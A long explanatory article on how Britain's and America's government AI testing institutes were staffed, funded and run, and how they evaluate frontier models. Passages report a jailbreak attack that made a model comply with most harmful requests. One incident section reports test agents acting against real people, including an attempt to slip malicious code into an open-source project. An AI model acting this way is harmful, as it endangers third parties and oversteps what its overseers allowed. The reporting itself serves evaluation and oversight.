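# AI Safety Community Staff in Government AI Testing Teams

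## Government AI testing teams and the AI safety community

Government AI testing teams examine the most advanced AI models for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as helping someone make a chemical weapon or break into a computer network. Britain and the United States set up the first of these teams in 2023. Few people in either civil service had tested a large AI model, so both governments had to recruit from outside. Some recruits came from alignment organisations, which mainly work on making AI systems act as their makers intend. Some came through effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has funded much of the research on AI risk.

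### What the teams test

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The term has no more precise meaning, and the group changes every few months as developers release new models. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology conceded that people disagree about the term. The department also included narrow AI systems, which do a single task, in the new institute's remit if their potential for harm was high.

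A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause serious harm. *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (FedScoop, 2026) describes a fairly simple one. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI systems, worked with the American institute on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions. The questions cover subjects such as designing and synthesising molecules, where the same procedure can yield a useful material or a harmful one. Experts chose the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Scale then tested about 30 frontier models on them. A typical model answered about half correctly, and the best answered about 67% correctly.

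DualChem was meant to measure "uplift", the help a model gives a person beyond what that person already knows. A model that recites a standard textbook gives a trained chemist almost no uplift, though it may give a beginner some. Scale also looked at whether models held back. They often recognised that a question had a harmful use and in most cases answered it anyway. This is a finding about safeguards, separate from the finding about knowledge. Scale kept the questions private because a model that was trained on a test can score well without having the ability. Even so, a score on written questions is weak evidence of whether a beginner could get through the laboratory work, and other evaluations try to get closer to the real task.

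The British department's 2023 paper set out four areas for early testing. The first two were misuse, including cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons, and harm to society, such as bias and manipulation. The institute would also test how well a system's safeguards resist attack, and look for abilities that could lead to loss of control, such as deceiving human operators or copying itself without permission. The department did not intend its evaluations as pass-or-fail tests.

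Pre-deployment testing means testing a model before its developer releases it to the public. The timing matters most for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained model for anyone to download, because nobody can recall one after release. Developers of other models can change the safeguards later, but by then many people may have used the models. To test an unreleased model, the tester needs a copy of it or a connection to it, and therefore the company's agreement.

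Companies also test their own models, and in 2023 they did most of the testing. The department gave two reasons for building a public team anyway: outsiders could not check the companies' results, and some tests touch on national security and require secret knowledge that only governments hold. The second reason also affects staffing, because a testing team needs people who know how nerve agents work and people who know how to get the best performance out of a language model, and few people know both.

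### The two institutes

The UK institute began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the prime minister and the technology secretary announced in April 2023. In November 2023 the government made it permanent and renamed it the AI Safety Institute, with the Taskforce's research team as its core. On 14 February 2025 it became the AI Security Institute. The UK government said in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute would concentrate on risks with security implications, set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office, and not work on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that the institute's work would not change. It has since moved from the science department to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, according to its official page.

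The American body sits inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Nextgov reported in *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) that it would keep testing models, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, while supporting a lighter approach to regulation. By October 2026 it had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The last change probably follows from an executive order of 29 September 2026. Compton (2026) reports in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that the order made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's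 preferred term for AI.

The British institute is much larger than the American one. The AI Security Institute says it has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, put the American budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British one. It also found that the US institute had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

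### What the institutes cannot do

Neither AI institute can block a model's release until its developer shows that it is safe, as an aviation authority can ground a new aircraft. The British founding paper said explicitly that the institute was not a regulator and would not be responsible for release decisions. The US institute works through voluntary agreements with developers. NIST, in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, assigns it to lead "unclassified evaluations" and to coordinate with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies. Those other agencies have their own staff and laboratories, so they are among the places testers might have come from.

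The UK institute's access to new models depended on goodwill in autumn 2026, because it had no power to compel companies to hand them over. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the White House asked leading AI companies to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Access returned after 17 days. The AI minister confirmed on 12 October that the institute was again testing the latest generation of models, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

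*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reported in October that the British government had proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still listed the lack of such powers among ten gaps in British law. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) noted that there was no legal right to model access and no power to halt a release.

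The committee also observed that voluntary cooperation and access to talent had made the institute's work possible, so the origin of the staff matters more here than it would in an ordinary regulator. A regulator with mediocre inspectors can still demand documents and refuse a licence, but a testing body without legal powers has to rely mostly on its staff to make it useful enough that companies want to work with it and ministers want to hear from it.

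### The AI safety community

The AI safety community consists of people and organisations whose main concern is severe harm from advanced AI. It has no membership list or governing body. Its several layers overlap, and staff move between them.

Nonprofit alignment organisations are the most distinctive part of the AI safety community. Redwood Research, in Berkeley, California, studies how to use AI systems safely even if they might be working against their operators. The Alignment Research Center, also in Berkeley, did theoretical work and set up a team to test models for dangerous abilities. That team became a separate organisation, METR, in 2023. In London, Apollo Research tests whether models deceive the people who use them. These groups are small, so losing a handful of staff to government noticeably affects any of them.

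OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other big AI developers have their own safety teams. People in these teams have worked directly on frontier models, often with more computing power than any nonprofit can afford. Some joined because they feared a catastrophe. Others are machine learning engineers who found the problems interesting or the job convenient, and might otherwise have joined another team at the same company.

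University groups form a third layer of the community. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which closed in 2024, trained or employed many people who later worked on AI risk elsewhere. But most university research on machine learning has no connection with this community, and a doctorate in the field does not by itself show whether its holder shares the community's views.

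The career pipeline around these employers grew largely out of EA. 80,000 Hours, a British nonprofit, advises people on how to do good with their careers and runs a job board that heavily features AI safety. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, pairs participants with experienced mentors for several months of research. The Horizon Institute for Public Service runs fellowships that place people with technical knowledge in American government offices and think tanks. Much of the money has come from Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its main backers are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. It has funded 80,000 Hours, MATS and Horizon, as well as Redwood Research.

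Someone can pass through this pipeline without sharing the outlook of those who built it. A Horizon fellow's only tie to EA may be the source of the stipend. A biologist may have had one advice call with 80,000 Hours and then found a government job through an ordinary advertisement. Others have spent their whole careers in alignment nonprofits, give away part of their income and think of EA as their community. Membership is a matter of degree, and most people relevant to a staffing count fall between these cases.

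Many of them also reject the EA label. Some disagree with the movement's philosophy. Others distanced themselves after the November 2022 collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's largest donors. Still others came to the same concerns independently of EA. Yoshua Bengio, who sits on the UK institute's advisory board, won the Turing Award for academic work on neural networks and began to warn about severe risks from AI late in his career. His main concern places him in the safety community, but he is not a product of EA. The safety community is therefore distinct from EA and considerably larger.

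Official descriptions of staff do not show who belongs to the AI safety community. The UK institute says that its technical staff have experience from "leading industry, academic and nonprofit labs", but all three kinds of lab have employed people from the safety community and people with no link to it. An engineer from an industry lab, for example, may have worked on alignment or on advertising.

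### Share and counterfactual effect

One question about these recruits is what share of the testing staff came from the safety community. Another is how much testing capacity the two governments would have had if those recruits had not been available. People often answer the second question with evidence about the first, though the two answers can differ greatly.

Suppose that ten testers complete four evaluations each in a year, 40 in all, and that six of the ten (60%) came from the safety community. Suppose also that each of those six posts had a runner-up from somewhere else, perhaps a bank's security department or a physics laboratory, who would have completed 3.5 evaluations a year. Without the community's recruits, the team would have completed 37 evaluations (16 plus 21), a loss of 7.5%. If instead only two of the six posts had such a runner-up and the other four would have stayed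 empty, the total would have been 23, a loss of 42.5%, even though the community's share of the staff is the same in both cases.

Staff from the community can also have a large effect when they are a small share of the team. Suppose only one of the ten members came from the community, but she wrote the software that the others use to run their tests. Losing her might halve the output of the other nine. If it did, and her post stayed empty, the team would complete 18 evaluations instead of 40, a 55% drop from losing 10% of its staff. Shared tools do matter this much in practice. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that several other national institutes use Inspect, the UK institute's evaluation software.

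The runner-up for a testing job is harder to assess than the arithmetic suggests, for two reasons. The counterfactual removes the whole AI safety community, so if the actual recruit came from Redwood Research, a runner-up from METR would be unavailable too. The runner-up might also already work in government. If the institute hired someone from the national cybersecurity agency instead, the institute would lose little, but the agency would lose an employee, so the government as a whole would gain less from that hire than the institute's output implies.

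The counterfactual also depends on both governments still deciding to build testing teams and giving them the same money. Members of the safety community had argued for government oversight of advanced AI before 2023, and without that advocacy the institutes might have come later or in another form. That would be an effect of the community's political influence, which it could have had without supplying any testers.

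## The work of testing a frontier model and the skills it needs

How much a testing team would lose without certain recruits depends on which of its jobs other people could do. The public record of one early test describes those jobs in detail. In autumn 2024 the British and American institutes, both then called the AI Safety Institute (AISI), jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the American developer Anthropic. Their *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* summarised the results on 19 November 2024, and the full technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) describes the methods and several mistakes. Today's models are far more capable, but testers still follow much the same steps.

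### One test from start to finish

The institutes first needed access to the model, so Anthropic gave them a pre-release version for a limited period. They shared their first findings with the company before it released the model on 22 October. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which UK AISI published that month, allowed one to two weeks for a quick automated test, including the report. A thorough test with human experts could take several weeks.

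The kind of access matters too. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a model that refuses may still have the knowledge. UK AISI therefore wanted a "helpful-only" version without that training, and the ability to switch off other safeguards and train the model further. It also wanted regular talks with the company's own testers. It may not always have got all of this. When Anthropic released the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, the Effective Altruism Forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* inferred from the company's wording that the UK institute had been given only the shallowest access. That was a guess, but it raised a reasonable worry that users with more time and newer techniques might find abilities that official testers had missed.

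The institutes chose four subjects: biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. Choosing well requires risk modelling, UK AISI's term for tracing how something a model can do could lead to a real harm, such as an attack on critical infrastructure. UK AISI noted that this often requires highly sensitive information about how the harm could happen and who might cause it. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, helped UK AISI write a private set of 115 requests for help with crimes. UK AISI kept its biology findings from this test private.

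Many of the tasks already existed. The US institute took 40 cybersecurity challenges from Cybench, a public collection drawn from professional hacking competitions, and five of the eight question sets in LAB-Bench, a public test of practical biology. The UK institute used 47 cyber challenges, 15 from a public competition and 32 written privately by security experts inside and outside the institute. In each one, the model must break into a computer system and find a hidden string of characters, the "flag". Private challenges take more work to write, but they can imitate a specific misuse and are less likely to appear in training data. They also become too easy as models improve, so the institute has built progressively harder cyber tests since 2023, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

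For its tests of software skills and general reasoning, the UK institute adapted just over half of the task groups from METR, a nonprofit testing organisation. Most of the estimates of how long each task should take came from METR's trials with human experts. The safety community therefore provided some of the test material as well as some of the staff, a contribution that a count of recruits does not include.

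Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability. For most of the joint test, it meant turning the model into an agent that could act on a computer. The testers' software sent the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of what had happened so far. The model reasoned in writing and proposed an action. The software turned the proposal into a command, ran it on an isolated virtual machine and added the result to the record. This loop continued until the model finished or ran out of steps. Before the real test, staff tried the agent on separate practice tasks, read the logs by hand and fixed what had gone wrong. They used separate tasks because tuning the agent on the test tasks would have inflated its score.

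Small details of the test setup changed the results. The US institute gave the model software for analysing DNA and protein sequences. The model answered questions about sequences slightly better than human experts when it had the software, and significantly worse than them when it didn't. The UK institute found after its full run that a change in its own systems was making one of the agent's tools time out. It also found that the agent was mishandling the name of the target machine. Fixing the two faults raised the model's performance, so the first scores had understated its ability.

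Elicitation also includes getting past refusals. The UK institute reused an attack it had developed against the older Sonnet, without adjusting it. The new model complied with 78% of a set of harmful requests on a single try, and with 98% at least once in five tries. The attack barely affected the model's score on difficult science questions, so it probably didn't make the answers much worse.

A model may fail a task once and solve it the next time, so the US institute let each model try each Cybench challenge ten times. With 40 challenges and four models, that made 1,600 attempts. Sonnet succeeded in 26.5% of its attempts but solved 32.5% of the challenges at least once. The share of challenges solved at least once is more relevant to a hacker who can see whether an attempt has worked and try again, while the success rate per attempt is more relevant to a criminal who gets only one chance.

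Human results help in interpreting these percentages. Cybench lists how long the first human team took to solve each challenge, from two minutes to almost 25 hours. None of the four models solved a challenge that had taken the first team longer than 75 minutes. The technical report acknowledges that competition teams give only a rough idea of how well people typically perform. In biology, LAB-Bench already included results from human experts, but those experts could decline to answer and the models could not. The US institute made the comparison fairer by giving the humans credit for each skipped question equal to their chance of guessing it correctly. Such baselines can go out of date. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models first matched its experts on open-ended chemistry and biology questions in 2024 and later beat them by up to 60%.

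A computer can grade a flag or a multiple-choice answer. Open-ended answers reveal more about what a model knows, but Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, writing for the UK institute, described how hard it is to write such questions and grade the answers automatically. In the joint test, the US institute had a language model rate answers to harmful requests from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. An early version often gave perfect marks to answers that the staff found unhelpful, so the staff graded 50 answers themselves and revised the grader to match their marks more closely. The final version gave the same mark as the staff on 32 of the 50 answers and came within one point on 47. But the staff had graded by intuition, without a written standard, so agreement with them is limited evidence that the grader was accurate.

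The statistics were simple. The institutes reported a standard error for each average, which is the standard deviation of the task scores divided by √N, where N is the number of tasks. These errors were large because there were so few tasks. In the published summary, Sonnet solved 32.5% of the Cybench challenges (13) and the best rival solved 35% (14). On the UK institute's "apprentice" challenges, Sonnet solved 36% (five of 14) and the best rival solved 29% (four). The two models were only one task apart in each comparison. Halving the standard error would take about four times as many tasks, and repeating the same ones would not help much.

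The report came out four weeks after the model. It warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that the model was safe or fit to release. US AISI and UK AISI published the results of another joint test soon afterwards, in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. OpenAI released o1 in December 2024.

### Where experience with frontier models was essential

The table lists the main profession each step draws on, with a judgement of how much the step required people already familiar with frontier models in 2023, when the UK institute was hiring its first testers.

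| Step | Main trade | Frontier experience needed in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Getting access | Machine learning engineering, negotiation | High |
| Choosing a threat | Cleared intelligence work, biology, cybersecurity | Low for misuse, high for loss of control |
| Building tasks | Cybersecurity, biology, machine learning engineering | Moderate |
| Elicitation | Machine learning engineering | Very high |
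| Repeated runs | Machine learning and software engineering | Moderate |
| Human baselines | Measurement statistics, with experts in the subject | Low |
| Grading | Biology or cybersecurity, with machine learning engineering | Moderate |
| Statistical uncertainty | Measurement statistics | Low |
| Reporting | Measurement statistics, cleared intelligence work | Low |

Elicitation was the hardest step to hand to a newcomer. A good software engineer could build the loop, but when an agent failed, someone had to judge whether the model lacked the ability or the set-up had caused the failure. In 2023 people mostly learned to make that judgement, and to break safeguards, by spending months with the models at a developer or at one of the few outside groups that tested them. Testers also needed inside knowledge to request the right access, because they would not ask for a helpful-only version if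 they had never heard of one.

The need for these skills fell as evaluation tools spread. By late 2024 the US institute was running Cybench on Inspect, the UK institute's evaluation software, so the US engineers did not have to write everything themselves. People outside the safety community also had experience with frontier models. An engineer who had spent two years making a commercial chatbot better at using software had many of the skills that elicitation requires.

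### The parts of testing capacity

Besides staff, a testing team needs access to models, computing power, knowledge of the subject, classified facilities and good standing with developers. More of one rarely makes up for a lack of another. In autumn 2026, companies withheld new models from the UK institute for 17 days, and it could not test them during that time despite having more than 100 technical staff.

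Computing power for testing can be cheap. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) put the average cost of a long attempt at a cyber challenge at about $10, and the maximum below $60. At the average price, five attempts at each of 71 challenges would cost about $3,550 per model, much less than an engineer's monthly salary. Costs rise with the number of models, the length of the tasks and the number of repeats, but the cost of computing need not be the main obstacle to tests of this kind.

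A team can get some subject knowledge from outside. In *Third progress report* (2024), Hogarth, who chaired the UK institute, counted more than 20 organisations working with it, including Pattern Labs, a security company, and FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI for biology. Such contractors add to a team's capacity but don't appear on its staff list.

Facilities for classified testing are harder to acquire. Classified tests need cleared staff, secure rooms and sometimes computers cut off from ordinary networks. The American institute's remit covers unclassified evaluations, so it depends on other agencies for classified ones.

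A testing team's standing with developers is partly personal and partly official. A tester who used to work at a company knows whom to ask when the model behaves oddly, and former colleagues are more likely to answer. Companies also have reasons to cooperate with a government whoever works for it, since it can offer them secret information about threats or regulate them later. Former safety researchers could add personal standing to the official standing the team would have had without them.

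### Measures and what they miss

Headcount is the easiest measure to find and the crudest. It weights someone who builds agents the same as someone who books travel, unless the institute counts technical staff separately. It also leaves out contractors and borrowed tools.

The UK institute preferred to count its staff's total years of experience with frontier AI, which Hogarth called its "core KPI" (main performance indicator). This measure usefully separates an experienced hire from a graduate, but it leaves out knowledge of pathogens and security clearances. In January 2024 the total was 168 years for a team with 23 technical researchers, so it probably includes many years spent on much weaker systems.

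Counting completed evaluations comes closer to measuring output, but it counts a two-week automated test the same as a two-month study with human experts. A team could raise its total by dropping the deeper tests, which are the most likely to settle whether a model really has a worrying ability.

Developers' system cards, which describe a new model and its tests, offer evidence from outside government. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* credited both institutes with pre-deployment testing of the upgraded Sonnet, and METR with a separate assessment. Such a credit confirms that the work took place but doesn't show whether the company changed anything as a result. The company also decides what to publish, and secret findings will never appear in a system card.

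The best measure of how much a testing team depends on particular recruits would be the number of thorough evaluations it has completed, with a record of who did the elicitation for each. The 2024 joint report names no individual testers, so outsiders cannot reconstruct that record even for the test they know most about.

### Signs of weak capacity

A weak test often produces a low score, which looks like good news. In July 2026 the UK institute found that its own cyber tests had been doing this. The cause was the token budget, the amount of text a model may read and write during one attempt. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.)

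UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* compared models' results at different token budgets. The institute estimated that the best models, given 2.5 million tokens per task, had an 80% chance of completing cyber tasks that take a skilled person about two hours. With 50 million tokens, the estimate rose to about 14 hours. Recent progress also looked about 60% steeper at the higher budget, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens. In one simulated attack on a network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model reached the end with fewer than 30 million tokens.

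How much a larger computing budget raises a model's score depends on the subject. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models in mathematics, medicine, software and general expert knowledge, and added the institute's existing cyber results. Budgets larger than testers usually allow raised scores by about 12 percentage points in advanced mathematics, though the test had only 12 problems and the results differed widely between models. On a set of medical questions, the gain was only 0.3 points. Extra computing seems to help most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running a program to see whether it fails. No single budget suits every test, so testers have to keep raising the budget until scores level off.

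A cap that was adequate in 2024 could be far too low two years later. In the joint test, halving the limit from 100 messages to 50 lowered Sonnet's success rate on Cybench by less than one percentage point, and the US institute concluded that raising it above 100 would probably make little difference. That was reasonable for Sonnet, but according to UK AISI, the assumption began to fail for cyber tasks with models released around November 2025. A team that had kept its old settings would have underestimated each new model by more, with no sign of the error in its results.

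The low cap was also partly deliberate. UK AISI had acknowledged that capping models at 2.5 million tokens understated what they could do, but without the cap they solved so many tasks that the institute could no longer estimate how long a task they could handle. The underlying problem was a shortage of harder tasks, which take security experts to write.

A team with weak capacity can also run its tests less safely. In late July 2026, agents in a UK AISI cyber test with open internet access acted against real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counted 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs and attributed 17 of the actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, the model tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, but a human maintainer rejected it. The institute found no resulting harm. Its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic, and staff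 stopped the runs within about an hour.

The institute had experienced testers but still lacked some basic protections. It did not monitor the agents' actions while the test ran. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the rules. The institute had also been slow to reconsider open internet access as models became more capable. These were mainly failures of security operations and quality control, and people from many other fields have the skills to handle both.

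According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the institute later scanned about 40,000 older test transcripts, containing almost four million messages, for similar behaviour. If 100 technical staff split the messages between them, each would have about 40,000, far too many to read by hand. An institute's testing capacity therefore has to include automated monitoring, which staff counts leave out.

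## How the UK recruited its testing team

When the technology investor Ian Hogarth became chair of the British taskforce in June 2023, the science department it belonged to employed about 1,500 civil servants, only one of whom was a frontier AI researcher. That researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had three years' experience in the field and had paused his doctorate in April to join. On 7 September, in the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), Hogarth wrote that the research team's combined experience had grown to more than 50 years in 11 weeks.

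Hogarth's progress reports are the main public record of the early hiring. Each one also advertised for applicants, so the reports name the most impressive recruits and give little detail about the rest.

### From one researcher to more than 100

| Date | Technical team | Combined experience in frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 researcher | 3 years |
| 7 September 2023 | Not stated | More than 50 years |
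| 30 October 2023 | Not stated | 150 years |
| 5 February 2024 | 23 researchers | 168 years |
| May 2024 | More than 30 researchers | Not stated |
| November 2026 | More than 100 technical staff | Not stated |

The figures up to February 2024 come from the first three progress reports. The May figure comes from the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), and the latest one from its home page.

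The team's total experience grew fastest just before the government's AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It rose by almost 100 years in the 53 days between the first two reports, or about 13 years a week. Over the next 14 weeks it rose by 18 years, just over one a week. In the third report, Hogarth described the months after the summit as a time to consolidate the team. Two senior researchers left in that period.

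In its second report, the Frontier AI Taskforce treated the rise from 50 to 150 years of combined experience as a tripling of the research team's capacity. That was generous, because a professor with ten years in the field who works one day a week can add as much to the total as five full-time engineers with two years each. The February figure averages 7.3 years per researcher if it covers only those 23 people.

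In February 2024, almost eight months after the taskforce started work, Hogarth announced that the team had begun testing leading companies' models before their release. The team then had less than a quarter of the technical staff it has now, and Hogarth wanted 50 to 60 technical researchers by the end of that year.

### The first recruits

The September 2023 report listed five places where the new researchers had worked. Two were companies, Microsoft and DeepMind. The other three, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety, belong to the AI safety community. The report did not specify whether the recruits from DeepMind had worked on safety there. It also gave no numbers for any employer, so the list does not show what share of the recruits came from the AI safety community.

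The reports give more detail about senior researchers. Yarin Gal, the first research director, ran a machine learning group at Oxford and remained an associate professor there. David Krueger, an assistant professor at Cambridge, helped plan the research programme. His group worked on deep learning and on AI alignment, which was not a stated focus of Gal's group.

Two more senior recruits joined in October 2023. Jade Leung had led OpenAI's work on the governance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking. Her doctorate was also on AI governance, so she brought more expertise in policy and safety procedures than in engineering. She became chief technology officer in May 2024. Rumman Chowdhury came from Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit she had co-founded, and had led an AI ethics team at Twitter. She specialised in the social harm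 that AI systems cause, a field whose researchers and employers were mostly separate from the alignment organisations.

Geoffrey Irving, whom Hogarth announced as a research director in February 2024, is the clearest case of a senior recruit from the safety community. He is best known for "debate", a proposal for supervising very capable AI by having systems argue against each other in front of a judge. He previously led the Reflection Team at OpenAI, which worked on AGI safety, and then the Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind. LawZero's short biography, *Geoffrey Irving*, also lists work outside alignment, including automated theorem proving at Google Brain and computational physics and geometry at employers including Pixar.

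The same announcement named Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, to lead work on AI's effects on society. Like some of the other recruits, he is hard to describe with a single label. He had collaborated with DeepMind, a leading AI developer, since it was a small start-up, while working as a university neuroscientist.

Press announcements of these hires don't show who stayed. The three reports from September to February introduced six senior researchers: Gal, Krueger, Leung, Chowdhury, Irving and Summerfield. By the third report, Krueger was returning to academia after six months, and Chowdhury and the institute had agreed to find other ways of working together, which left four of the six.

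Civil servants did much of the organising. Ollie Ilott, the first director, had run the prime minister's domestic private office and, before that, the Cabinet Office's Covid strategy team. Nate Burnikell had worked on the Covid response and the scheme that housed Ukrainian refugees. According to his official biography, *Nate Burnikell*, he was head of safety in the original taskforce and later led the institute's technical research and evaluation teams. These two careers suggest that the government could manage a testing team with its own people, even though it had almost nobody to do the testing.

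### Why the team grew so quickly

Hogarth had unusually direct access to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. The government announced in *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* that he would report directly to Sunak and the technology secretary. It promised the taskforce the same agility and delegated authority as the Vaccine Taskforce, which had secured Britain's Covid vaccines. According to the September report, however, the Treasury's ordinary spending controls still applied, and the department's most senior official remained accountable for the money. The connection to Downing Street probably helped more by moving people and removing obstacles than by suspending rules. Sunak's office, for instance, released Ilott to the taskforce.

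The taskforce also started with £100 million, far more than it needed for salaries. According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), staff below the senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 a year. If all 23 researchers in February 2024 had earned that much, their salaries would have totalled about £3.3 million a year. The rest could pay for contractors and computing, and the size of the budget showed candidates that the government was serious.

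Pay was still a disadvantage. Hogarth wrote in October 2023 that persuading leading researchers to join was the taskforce's hardest problem, and that it could not match what companies paid. He hoped the mission would attract them. To narrow the gap, the institute advertises technical jobs with a "technical talent allowance" on top of the base salary. Hogarth had been an early investor in Anthropic. To avoid a conflict of interest, he sold his stake after joining, a choice he described to the New York Times as "expensive".

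Researchers also needed AI models and computers to work with. In June 2023 several large AI companies promised the taskforce early and deeper access to their models, and in September Hogarth wrote that this would give his researchers what they needed for evaluations. At the end of October, however, the taskforce was still working with the companies to secure that access. Downing Street's data science team helped to provide the first computers, but the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol, which the taskforce was promoting to researchers, had not yet been built. The researchers who joined that summer and autumn were therefore relying largely on promises. A government with weaker links to the companies would have found it harder to make those promises believable.

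Immigration rules also helped. According to the AI Security Institute's careers page, it can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor visas, whereas people in non-technical roles must meet the civil service's nationality requirements. The institute can therefore recruit internationally, but some recruits may not have lived in Britain long enough to get security clearance. The intermediate level usually requires at least two years of recent residence, and the highest usually requires ten. Not every job needs vetting, so a new arrival could start testing a model's coding ability long before being allowed to see the most sensitive intelligence about who might misuse it.

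Recruitment through personal networks was the most closely tied to the safety community and the hardest to measure. After a trip to the San Francisco Bay Area, Hogarth thanked AI researchers who had been telling people they knew to join. Some had also used their standing with company leaders to promote the taskforce's work. Well-known recruits attracted others. Hogarth recalled that a candidate in July 2023 had doubted the taskforce would ever get "someone like Geoffrey Irving". After Irving joined, the February report named him, Gal, Leung and Summerfield as colleagues an applicant might want to work with.

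The taskforce was also advertising openly. Its October report linked to an online form and to LinkedIn advertisements for senior research engineers and software engineers. Neither the reports nor the job pages show how many people were hired through each route. A researcher who heard about a job from a friend might have seen the advertisement a week later, so examples of hiring through personal networks do not prove that the networks were necessary. They may have mattered most in the summer of 2023, when the taskforce had no track record and candidates had to rely on the word of people they trusted.

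### Partners and contracts

The taskforce hired organisations as well as people. By the end of October 2023 it had 11 partners. Four came from the AI safety community:

- ARC Evals, the testing team that became METR, had already assessed models for OpenAI and Anthropic. The taskforce asked it to help assess risks just beyond the abilities of existing models.
- Redwood Research advised on the same work.
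- The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, helped the taskforce work with the wider scientific community before the summit.
- Apollo Research worked on loss of human control, including the possibility that a model might deceive its developers.

The other seven had different origins. RAND is a large American research nonprofit with a long history in defence policy, and Trail of Bits is a cybersecurity company. Gryphon Scientific specialised in biological risks. Faculty and Advai are British AI companies, and OpenMined builds software for sharing data and models securely. The Collective Intelligence Project, which designs ways for the public to take part in decisions about technology, seconded its two founders, Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, to the taskforce. People counting staff differ on whether to include secondees.

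A partner can also bring experience with frontier developers' models that doesn't appear in any personnel list. Heidy Khlaaf, who led the Trail of Bits work, came from outside the alignment organisations. She specialised in checking software for systems where a failure could endanger people, and at OpenAI she had led the safety evaluation of Codex, a model that writes code.

Public contracts show how much of this help the government bought. Contracts Finder (2023), the government's online register, lists 24 July 2023 as the start date of the first Trail of Bits contract, which was for cyber evaluations. That contract had already ended when the September progress report presented the partnership as just beginning. The table lists seven early contracts and the date the register published each notice.

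| Supplier | Work | Contract period | Value | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trail of Bits | Cyber evaluations | 24 July to 21 August 2023 | £164,700 | 21 August 2023 |
| Trail of Bits | Cyber evaluations | 4 to 18 September 2023 | £88,000 | 6 October 2023 |
| Faculty | AI safety research | 5 September to 3 November 2023 | £487,325 | 4 October 2023 |
| Trail of Bits | Cyber evaluations | 18 September to 30 October 2023 | £406,100 | 6 October 2023 |
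| Trail of Bits | Evaluation of safeguards | 1 January to 1 April 2024 | £255,600 | 15 January 2024 |
| Rethink Priorities | Building evaluation tasks | 8 January to 29 March 2024 | £232,518 | 15 February 2024 |
| Gryphon Scientific | Not stated | 15 January to 8 April 2024 | £392,487 | 23 January 2024 |

Together they come to about £2.03 million. Comparing that with a staff count requires a guess about daily rates. The Trail of Bits contract that began on 18 September lasted six weeks, or 30 working days. If the company charged £1,500 per person per day, £406,100 would pay for about nine people working full time. At £3,000 a day, it would pay for four or five. Either would be a large addition to a team that had only 23 technical researchers more than three months later.

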